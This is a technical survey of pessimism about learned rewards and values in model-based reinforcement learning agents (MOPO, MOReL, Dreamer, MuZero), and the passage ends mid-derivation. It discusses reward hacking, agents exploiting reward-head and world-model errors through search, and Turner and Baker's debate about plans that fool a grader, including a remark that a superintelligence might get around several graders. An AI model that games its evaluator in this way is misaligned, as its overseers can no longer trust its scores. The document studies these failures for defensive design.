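# Pessimism about learned rewards and values in model-based reinforcement learning agents

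## What a model-based agent learns about its objective

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and works out its behaviour partly or wholly from those predictions. It usually predicts both the reward itself and how much reward lies ahead over the longer term. These estimates come from limited data, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring option will tend to pick one whose score is too high. The standard remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each option by a deliberately low estimate, and a lower one where data are scarce. A related body of theory is stricter and judges a policy by the least favourable reward function in a set of candidates. How close pessimism can come to that standard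 depends on what the agent has learned about its objective and which part of the agent stores that information.

### States, rewards and values

Most work in the field describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) writes it as $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, r, \mu_0, \gamma)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a)$ the reward, $\mu_0$ the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state holds everything from the past that matters for the future.

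A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by $\gamma$, and the value function is the return to expect from a state if the agent follows $\pi$ from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

A robot at a junction can turn left or right. Turning left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Turning right gives no reward and leads into a corridor, where the next step gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the left turn returns 1 and the right turn returns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so right is better. A policy that chooses by tossing a fair coin has a value at the junction of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.4. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the right turn returns 0.8, so left is better.

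Real agents tend to use discount factors much closer to 1. DreamerV3 and MuZero (on Atari games), both described below, use 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away still counts half as much as an immediate one.

### Why a world model includes a reward predictor

A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from the agent's actions. The term now covers video generators and much else, but *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that model-based reinforcement learning often uses it more narrowly for a learned transition function $\hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ coupled with a reward predictor $\hat R(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$.

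Running the model forward produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of states and actions that never took place, so the environment provides no rewards for it. If the designers have the reward function as a formula, they can use it to score the imagined states. Otherwise a network has to estimate the reward, and the part that does so is the reward predictor, or reward head.

The reward head learns to predict only the recorded reward, the number logged with each state and action. Yu and colleagues, for example, took the logs of a simulated cheetah learning to run, replaced the rewards with ones that favoured jumping, and trained their agent on the relabelled data. The agent therefore learned a different reward from the same movements. If a broken sensor or a badly chosen formula corrupts the logged rewards, a reward head with no prediction error will reproduce the corruption.

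### Learning from a fixed dataset: MOPO and MOReL

MOPO and MOReL both do offline reinforcement learning: they learn a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction. MOPO trains an ensemble, several networks fitted independently to the same task, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and the reward together:

$$\hat T(s_{t+1}, r \mid s_t, a_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(s_t, a_t),\, \Sigma(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

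The algorithm then rolls the model forward a few steps from states in the dataset, stores the generated transitions, and trains a policy on a mixture of real and generated data. Because the dataset never grows, new experience cannot correct a mistaken model, so MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) follows the same broad plan with an ensemble of four dynamics models. It trains the policy by natural policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters step by step towards higher return in the model. The published version assumes a known reward function and has no reward head, though people often describe it as having one. The paper only mentions that the reward could be learned from data instead. MOReL's pessimism acts through the dynamics. Wherever the four models disagree too much, the agent is sent to a low-reward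 state that it cannot leave.

### Learning in imagination: Dreamer

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn almost all their behaviour inside the world model. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the second generation replaced Gaussian latent states with categorical ones, and the third changed how the networks predict rewards and values so that one set of hyperparameters could work for very different tasks. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced the third generation, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and the work appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats DreamerV3 as the representative agent of its type.

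In DreamerV3 an encoder compresses each observation $x_t$, such as a screen image, into a discrete code $z_t$, while a recurrent network carries a memory $h_t$. The pair forms the latent state. Separate heads predict from it the reward $r_t$, a flag $c_t$ for whether the episode continues, and the observation itself. The training loss has three parts, with weights 1, 1 and 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t)$$

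$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)$$

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and sg blocks the training signal from passing through a term. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ trains the model to predict the next code before the next image arrives, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ trains the encoder, more weakly, to produce codes that are easy to predict. Both losses have a floor of 1, so they stop affecting training once the KL falls below 1.

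Behaviour comes next. Starting from the latent states of replayed experience, the world model and the actor generate imagined rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps. The value head, or critic, learns to predict a blended target, the $\lambda$-return:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda) v_t + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big), \qquad R^\lambda_T = v_T$$

The rewards $r_t$ here come from the reward head and the values $v_t$ from the critic itself, with $\lambda$ setting the mix. The actor then learns to make an action more probable when its $\lambda$-return exceeds the critic's estimate, and less probable when it falls short:

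$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{actor}} = -\sum_{t}\Big[\mathrm{sg}\Big(\frac{R^\lambda_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}\Big)\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)]\Big]$$

$S$ tracks the spread of returns, and the entropy term $\mathrm{H}$, with a small weight $\eta$, rewards randomness so that the agent keeps exploring. Unlike the actor, the critic has a second loss, with weight 0.3, that uses actual rewards recorded in replayed experience. When DreamerV3 acts in the environment, it samples from the actor without lookahead.

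*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the newest Dreamer, which replaces the recurrent network with a transformer and learns offline from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without interacting with the game. The reward head learns yes-or-no rewards for 20 tasks, derived from logged game events, and the policy head first learns to imitate the human players' actions. Training then freezes the transformer and improves the policy in imagination, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The resulting agent collected diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long episodes. Like MOPO, Dreamer 4 learns from a fixed dataset, but it constrains the policy by keeping it close to human behaviour instead of using an estimate of the model's error.

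### Learning for search: MuZero

MuZero keeps a planner, a procedure that compares imagined futures at the moment of decision. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The agent learns three functions. The first turns past observations into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third outputs a value and a policy prior, which is an initial guess at which actions are worth exploring. Monte Carlo tree search uses all three to choose a move, building a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. It runs 50 simulations per decision on Atari and 800 in board games.

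Training unrolls the model for $K = 5$ steps along a recorded trajectory and compares its outputs with three targets:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k_t) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k_t) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k_t)\Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The reward target $u$ is the observed reward. On Atari, the value target $z$ is the discounted sum of ten observed rewards plus the search's value estimate for the state ten steps later. The policy target $\pi$ is the distribution of the search's visits across actions. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. In board games, where the only reward is the final result, the loss has no reward term. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no term trains the latent state to reproduce what the agent saw.

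Later agents have kept this structure. EfficientZero (2021) added a loss term that pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the real next one. In EfficientZero V2, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep that term and add a form of search that handles continuous actions. They report better results than DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks. They also propose averaging value targets over the search's imagined trajectories, which lets errors in the predicted reward affect the value head more directly. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on EfficientZero V2 and still trains separate reward, value and policy predictors.

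| Agent | Reward head, and its data | Value head, and its data | Actor, and its data | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Yes: rewards in a fixed dataset | Critic inside the policy optimiser: real and imagined transitions | Yes: real and imagined transitions | Actor |
| MOReL | None: reward function assumed known | Depends on the policy optimiser | Yes: rollouts in the pessimistic model | Actor |
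| DreamerV3 | Yes: replayed rewards | Yes: imagined rollouts, plus replayed rewards | Yes: imagined rollouts | Actor |
| Dreamer 4 | Yes: rewards labelled onto a fixed dataset | Yes: imagined rollouts | Yes: human actions, then imagined rollouts | Actor |
| MuZero | Yes, except in board games: observed rewards | Yes: observed rewards plus search values | Policy prior: visit counts from search | Tree search |

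### A partly explicit objective

Each agent listed with a reward head in the table has a partly explicit objective, because that head outputs the estimated reward as a number. An engineer can read the number for any latent state, compare it with the logged reward, subtract a penalty from it, or replace the head. The value head and the actor also output numbers, but training has mixed the reward signal with everything else in their weights, so an engineer can't read or adjust the reward separately there.

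If an engineer lowers the estimated reward in the corridor from 2 to 1, a planner that looks two steps ahead computes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the right turn at the junction and goes left at its next decision. A planner that looks only one step ahead and takes the rest from the value head still computes 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and goes right, because nobody has retrained the value head. An actor also keeps going right until it is trained further with the new estimate. *Fractional Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) correctly describes the learning of Dreamer's actor as completely dependent on the reward and value predictions, but changes to those predictions no longer affect the actor once training ends.

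The share of the return that comes from explicitly predicted rewards can be small. If an agent receives the same reward at every step forever, then at a discount of 0.997 the first 16 steps account for 1 − 0.997¹⁶, or just under 5 per cent, of the total return. With a horizon like DreamerV3's, the value head has to supply the rest. The same applies to MuZero, even though it searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the trained agent still played Atari well with a single simulation, which in effect means acting from the policy prior alone, and they suggest that the prior had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". In board games, MuZero has no reward loss, so the value head and the prior represent the entire objective.

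Interpreting the reward head's output also requires knowing which situation the predicted reward is for. Dreamer's decoders can turn an imagined latent state back into a picture. MuZero has no decoder, so someone inspecting its search tree sees a predicted reward attached to a vector that need not correspond to anything on the screen.

### Uncertainty and pessimism

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as a fair coin toss, which stays unpredictable even after a million tosses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. Pessimism about a learned reward mainly addresses epistemic uncertainty, because the reward estimate may be wrong where data is lacking.

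A single network is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty. The reward heads of DreamerV3 and MuZero (on Atari) output probabilities over a range of possible rewards. Training fits those probabilities to the rewards that occurred, so their spread reflects the randomness of the reward where data are plentiful, and nothing constrains it where data are missing. The usual solution is to train an ensemble. MOReL's four models start from different random weights and see the data in different orders. They should agree where the data determine the answer but can differ elsewhere, so their disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

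Suppose four reward heads predict 1, 1, 3 and 3 for the corridor, and all four predict 1 for the left turn. The corridor's average is 2, and an agent that uses the average goes right for 1.8. A pessimistic agent might subtract one standard deviation, which is 1 for the corridor and 0 for the left turn. That leaves 0.9 for going right and 1 for going left, so it goes left. It gives up some return if the corridor's true reward is 2, but is protected if the true reward is 1. This protection depends on the heads disagreeing where their predictions are wrong. If a faulty sensor logged a 3 on every trip down the corridor, all four heads would predict 3 and the penalty would be zero.

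## How planning finds and exploits prediction errors

An agent that chooses the plan with the highest predicted return tends to choose an overrated one, even if each prediction is unbiased (right on average). A plan can rank first because it is good or because its prediction error happens to be large and positive, so choosing the top-ranked plan favors plans with positive errors.

### The size of the selection effect

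Suppose that $N$ plans all have the same true return $\mu$. The agent scores plan $i$ as $V_i = \mu + e_i$, where the errors $e_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The winning score exceeds the truth by the largest of the $N$ errors, and a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the average size of that error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e_i\big] = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

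Here $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single draw falls below $x$. The integral is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. After that it grows slowly, reaching only 4.9 for a million plans. If the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ instead of 1, these figures scale by $\sigma$.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Their simplest case, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options worth exactly zero and an average winning score of 0.85. The effect doesn't depend on the bell curve or on independent errors. If $i^*$ is the winner and every estimate is unbiased, then

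$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i V_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}]$$

The first inequality holds because the average of a maximum is never below the largest of the averages. The second holds because no plan is worth more than the best one.

The gap narrows when the true returns lie far apart, because prediction errors then affect which plan is chosen less often. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper replaced some faulty simulation figures but confirmed this pattern. With two plans whose true returns differ by $\Delta$, the chosen plan's predicted return exceeds its true return by an average of $\sqrt{2}\,\varphi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$, which is 0.56 at $\Delta = 0$, 0.44 at $\Delta = 1$ and 0.21 at $\Delta = 2$.

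Errors that all the plans share don't affect the comparison between them. If the errors of every pair of plans have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Plans from a single world model often pass through the same states and share some of their errors, so the figures for independent errors are probably too high for a real planner with the same number of candidates.

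### When a penalty changes the choice

If all the plans really are equally good, the agent loses nothing by picking an overrated one, even though the result falls short of the predicted score. The loss comes when some scores are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* points to a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which showed that if reliability varies enough between options, picking the one with the top score is predictably the wrong choice.

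An agent might have one familiar plan with a true return of 1, which it predicts exactly, and 100 unfamiliar plans with true returns of 0, which it predicts with standard normal errors. The highest prediction among the unfamiliar plans averages 2.5, so the agent almost always chooses one of them and gets 0.

Subtracting 2 from every score lowers the familiar plan to −1 and the best unfamiliar one to about 0.5, so the agent still chooses the unfamiliar plan. In general, $\arg\max_i (V_i - c) = \arg\max_i V_i$ for any constant $c$. A penalty can help only if it is larger where the errors are larger.

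Suppose the agent subtracts $k$ times the standard deviation of each plan's error from that plan's predicted score. The familiar plan keeps its score of 1. The agent picks the familiar plan 10 per cent of the time with $k = 1$, 87 per cent of the time with $k = 2$, and almost always with $k = 3$. With 1,000 unfamiliar plans instead of 100, it picks the familiar plan only 26 per cent of the time at $k = 2$, so a penalty that is large enough when the agent searches few plans can be too small when it searches more.

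A constant penalty on every step can change which plan the agent prefers, unlike a constant subtracted from each plan's total return, because longer plans incur the penalty more times. At the junction from the previous section, going left returned 1 after one step and going right returned 1.8 after two. Subtracting 2 from each step's reward gives −1 for left and −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2 for right, so the agent now goes left only because that episode ends sooner.

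### Sampling, gradients and policy training

Agents search for high scores in different ways, and some find errors much faster than others.

The selection arithmetic applies most directly to a planner that samples many action sequences and keeps the best. In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) added such a planner to a Dreamer-style agent. It draws 256 sequences of eight actions, rolls each out four times in the world model, and repeatedly draws new sequences based on the 32 best. Because the search selected the winning sequence for its high score, the agent scores it again with four fresh rollouts. It does the same for the sequence the actor would have chosen, and carries out the planned action only if the planned sequence's score exceeds the actor's by more than twice the standard deviation of the actor's rollouts.

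The planner was used only to collect training data, and the actor was tested without it. On three precision tasks with a simulated robot arm, actors trained with restricted planning averaged 53 per cent success, compared with 32 per cent when the agent carried out every planned action during training and 8 per cent for the base agent, which had no planner. The advantage over unrestricted planning was largest on an assembly task (75 per cent against 29), but unrestricted planning did slightly better on a hand-insertion task (53 per cent against 49).

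Fresh rollouts correct for lucky draws from the world model, but they use the same model. If its reward head predicts too high a reward for a state, it will do so in the fresh rollouts too. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their comparison can't correct errors that the two sequences share.

A planner can instead follow gradients. The reward head is differentiable, so the planner can calculate how each number in the action sequence affects the predicted return and adjust them all to raise it. Suppose a plan consists of 1,000 numbers (50 joints over 20 steps, say), the true return is flat nearby, and the prediction has a spurious slope of 0.01, up or down, in each number. Moving every number by 0.1 in the favourable direction raises the predicted return by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. Moving each number by 0.1 up or down at random typically changes the prediction by only about 0.03, and the best of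 1,000 such attempts raises it by about 0.1. Since the true return is flat, these gains are all prediction error, and a single gradient step produces ten times as much of it as the best of 1,000 random samples.

DreamerV3 avoids this particular route because its actor loss applies a stop-gradient to the return. No derivative flows back through the reward head, so the actor learns only from how well its sampled actions scored.

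But policy training can reach overrated states without following such gradients or comparing whole plans. As the actor comes to favour highly scored states, later imagined rollouts spend more time in them, and further updates strengthen this preference. Thousands of small updates can add up to a thorough search. An agent that still interacts with its environment will eventually visit the overrated states, record their true rewards and correct the reward head, but an offline agent never gets that correction.

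### How a small reward error compounds

An error matters more if the agent can return to it again and again. Suppose the reward head predicts 0.5 too much in a state where the agent can stay as long as it likes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error adds

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.5 = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 50$$

to the predicted return. At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, it adds 167. The same error in a state that the agent passes through once adds at most 0.5.

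An error of this kind easily reverses the agent's choice. Suppose one state has a true reward of 1 per step, which gives a return of 100 at a discount of 0.99, and another has a true reward of 0.6 but a predicted reward of 1.1. The agent chooses the second state because its predicted return is 110, but receives a return of only 60. Distance only partly reduces the effect, because an overrated state 100 steps away still adds about 18 to the predicted return through the error.

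Short imagined rollouts don't remove the problem either. A 16-step rollout directly includes only 7.4 of the 50, but the value head learns from the same inflated rewards and can add the rest. The value head can also inflate its own estimates when rollouts are cut short.

### Misordered policies

These examples involve a wrong reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, studies the case where the reward is correct and the transition model is wrong. Write $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when transitions follow $\mathcal{T}$. The paper defines two transition models $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{T}'$ as exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

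$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

If $\mathcal{T}$ is the real environment and $\mathcal{T}'$ the learned model, this means that $\pi$ is better in the real environment but worse in the model. The test depends only on how the model ranks policies, so a model that overstates every return by 50 still passes, just as a uniform penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. But even if a model's returns are accurate to three decimal places, it fails if it swaps two policies whose real returns are closer than that.

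The definition follows the one for reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022), which holds the environment fixed and varies the reward. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. People usually apply the term to a written reward that misses what its designers wanted, but the mathematics fits a learned reward head equally well. The recorded reward is then one function and the head's prediction is the other, and the pair is hackable if the head predicts more reward for some policy than for another that actually earns more.

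The paper shows that every pair of transition models is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless either model is trivial (every policy has the same return) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically). An open subset is roughly some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Sets that contain one include all stationary policies (those that don't change over time), all policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and all policies that are almost deterministic. Restricting the agent to good policies therefore doesn't rule out a reversal.

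The proof compares the two models' gradients, where a model's gradient at a policy is the direction of change that raises its return fastest. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy in the open subset, then some direction raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along that direction give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the gradients instead point the same way throughout the subset, they must do so for all policies, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the two models must therefore be equivalent. The same argument applies to reward functions and recovers the corresponding theorem of Skalse and colleagues.

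For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always a different, non-trivial reward function that doesn't reverse the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their statement, that the policies' visit counts (how often each one takes each action in each state, discounted) must not all lie on one line. The paper also shows that no such guarantee holds for transition models. In its counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and a third falls in between, whatever the transitions are. The guarantee fails because no two transition models differ in the required way, but this is harmless because they all rank the policies identically. A finite list also allows some model error. If the true returns all differ by at least $g$, a model whose error on each return is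 less than $g/2$ can't reverse any pair.

### Why reward errors are the more general problem

Exploitation implies hacking, because any reversal caused by a wrong transition model can also be caused by a wrong reward. Suppose a wrong model ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$, although $\pi$ is better in the real environment under the true reward. Let $\mathcal{F}^\pi$ be the visit counts of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, and define a new reward $\mathcal{R}' = \mathcal{F}^{\pi'} - \mathcal{F}^{\pi}$, which rewards whatever $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$. Under $\mathcal{R}'$, the real-environment return of $\pi'$ exceeds that of $\pi$ by $\|\mathcal{F}^{\pi'} - \mathcal{F}^{\pi}\|^2$, which is positive, so $\mathcal{R}'$ also ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$.

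Some reward errors change the ranking of policies in ways that no transition error could. Suppose the true reward is 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and the wrong reward swaps these values. Always choosing A is better under the true reward, while always choosing B is better under the wrong one. Because the rewards depend only on the action and both policies ignore the state, an error about transitions could not change either policy's return.

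The constructed reward is artificial, and nothing suggests that a reward head would learn it. But because the converse fails, a safeguard that checks only for errors in predicted transitions can miss a reversal that comes entirely from the reward head.

### A safe horizon

Since some reversal is almost always possible, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers when large ones are impossible. Two transition models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if each prefers its own favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. Assume rewards between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the models' next-state probabilities for any state and action (the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

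$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

This is the best possible bound of its kind. Roughly, the horizon is safe if it is shorter than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. DreamerV3's discount corresponds to a horizon of 333 steps. To rule out reversals larger than 1 at that horizon, $\delta$ must be below about 0.000009. If reversals of up to a tenth of the maximum possible return are acceptable, $\delta$ can be as large as about 0.0003. This is still demanding because $\delta$ is the worst error over all states and actions, including ones that never appear in the data. Nobody can measure that error for a neural network trained on images.

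The formula assumes a correct reward. If the transitions are right and the reward head is wrong by at most $e$ per step, every predicted return is off by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, so no reversal can exceed that amount. With $e = 0.5$ and a discount of 0.99, the limit is 50, as in the example of the overrated state.

### Which reversals an optimiser meets

The theorems establish that a misordered pair of policies exists. They don't show that an optimiser will ever have to choose between the two, or that the mistake would be serious. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety.

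One of its examples illustrates the gap. The environment has three states, and a single number $\theta$ sets the probability of taking the better action in each, so a higher $\theta$ is always better in reality. In one faulty model, the predicted return falls as $\theta$ rises from 0 to about 0.3 and increases after that. An optimiser that increases predicted return in small steps will reach $\theta = 1$, the best policy, if it starts at 0.5, but $\theta = 0$, the worst, if it starts at 0.2. In another faulty model, the predicted return falls over the whole range, so every starting point leads to the worst policy. Both models count as exploitable under the theorem, which doesn't distinguish between them.

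The mere existence of these reversals is therefore a weak reason for alarm. However, an optimiser does not encounter them purely by chance, because it moves towards high predicted returns, where the predictions are more likely than elsewhere to be too high.

### Should an agent maximise a learned evaluation?

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, draw on the optimizer's curse to argue that designers should avoid altogether systems in which one part proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them, with the grader's output as the main thing the system maximises. A plan that fools the grader into giving a high score meets such a system's objective. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so any realistic grader will badly overrate some of them, and a stronger search is more likely to find those plans.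 Turner and Baker think that improving the grader only starts a contest between it and the part that proposes plans, and that designers will lose that contest.

They illustrate this with two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his model of his mother would rate highly. At first the children behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that the model gives higher ratings to some things unrelated to hard work, and eventually he finds a meaningless series of scribbles that it rates at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

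Turner and Baker object to maximising a grader's output, not to every use of a grader. Someone who thinks of five plans and picks the one that sounds the most fun isn't maximising in their sense. Turner also exempted using an evaluator to train an actor, as Dreamer does. That exemption seems too broad when an actor trains for a long time against a fixed reward head, because training can push the actor towards the head's errors even if it doesn't search when choosing actions.

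Several readers doubted that the design can be avoided. One replied that planning may be too useful to give up, in which case researchers will have to find a safe way to do it. Another argued that an AI that maximises will beat one that doesn't in a fair competition. Turner answered that he did not object to planning in general, and that he himself considers at most three plans in most planning sessions. Considering so few plans moves part of the problem to the process that generates them.

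Limited search does reduce the selection effect. Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, builds on the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of policies instead of taking the best. If the policies come from an ordinary base distribution $\gamma$, such as a model of human behaviour, then for any non-negative cost $c$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}[c(\pi)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \gamma}[c(\pi)]$$

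where $p$ is the quantilizer's distribution. With $q = 0.1$, hidden costs can be at most ten times their usual level. In the earlier case of equally good plans with standard normal errors, a random choice from the top tenth has an average excess of about 1.75, and this hardly changes if the agent considers a million plans instead of 1,000.

Gillen proposes setting the strength of the search by how reliable the learned evaluation has proved on ordinary policies. The agent then chooses the distribution

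$$p = \arg\max_p \min_{V \in G(p)} \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}[V(\pi)]$$

where $G(p)$ contains every value function that the reliability bound still allows. This is already a form of worst-case reasoning, since the agent prepares for the least favourable evaluation in a set. Its protection comes at the price of some performance, and one commenter warned that developers will always be tempted to let the agent optimise a little harder. Another raised a known difficulty with quantilizers in planning: a series of individually ordinary actions can make up a very unusual plan.

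Pessimism keeps the search but changes the score it maximises. A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay suggested training many graders from different starting points and choosing plans that score well with little disagreement, though he suspected that a superintelligence could still find a way around them. Turner objected, fairly, that the proposing part would still be trying to trick each grader, but tricking them all with the same plan can be much harder than tricking one. With four graders whose errors are independent, averaging alone reduces the winning plan's overestimate from 3.2 to 1.6 in a search over 1,000 plans, before any penalty for disagreement. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the graders share. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.5 across plans, the same search will find a plan that the graders jointly overrate by about 1.6, even with a thousand graders.

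## Subtracting uncertainty from the predicted reward: MOPO and MOReL

MOPO and MOReL, both published in 2020, lower the score of any policy that relies on uncertain predictions. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every imagined step, and the penalty is larger where the model's predictions are less certain. MOReL leaves the reward unchanged until the agent takes an action whose outcome the model can't predict reliably, then ends the rollout with a large penalty. Both methods come with a proof that the lowered score is, at least approximately, a lower bound on the policy's true return.

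### From transition error to return error

Assume for now that the agent knows the reward function $r$ and has learned only the transitions. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ its expected return in the learned model. Yu and colleagues start from the telescoping lemma, an exact formula for the difference between the two returns.

Picture a run that follows the learned model for $j$ steps and the real environment from then on, and call its expected return $W_j$. Then $W_0 = J_T(\pi)$ and $W_\infty = J_{\hat T}(\pi)$, so the gap is the sum of all the differences $W_{j+1} - W_j$. The two runs in each difference match up to state $s_j$ and action $a_j$. One then takes its next state from the model and the other from the environment, and afterwards both follow the environment, where the expected return is $V^\pi$. Hence

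$$W_{j+1} - W_j = \gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[G^\pi(s_j,a_j)\big], \qquad G^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V^\pi(s')]$$

Write $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi[f]$ for the expected discounted sum of a quantity $f(s_t,a_t)$ along an imagined rollout of $\pi$. Adding up the differences gives

$$J_{\hat T}(\pi) - J_T(\pi) = \gamma\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_\pi\big[G^\pi\big]$$

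The error in the predicted return from each imagined step is the value of the state the model predicts minus the value of the state the agent would really reach. A wrong prediction adds no error if the two states have equal value.

The agent can't compute $G^\pi$, because it doesn't know the true values, but it can bound it. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $D$ of the probability from one set of next states to another can then change the expected value by at most $D$ times that range:

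$$|G^\pi(s,a)| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}\big(\hat T(s,a),\, T(s,a)\big)$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance from the previous section. Yu and colleagues allow rewards from $-r_{\max}$ to $r_{\max}$, which doubles the range of values, but their inequality omits the resulting factor of 2. They also offer a variant for values that change smoothly from state to state, in which small prediction errors count for less than large ones. They prefer the total variation version because nobody can check the smoothness assumption in advance.

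### The penalised reward and its guarantee

Suppose the agent has a function $u(s,a)$ that is never smaller than $D_{TV}(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a))$. Yu and colleagues call this an admissible error estimator. Setting $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, they define the penalised reward

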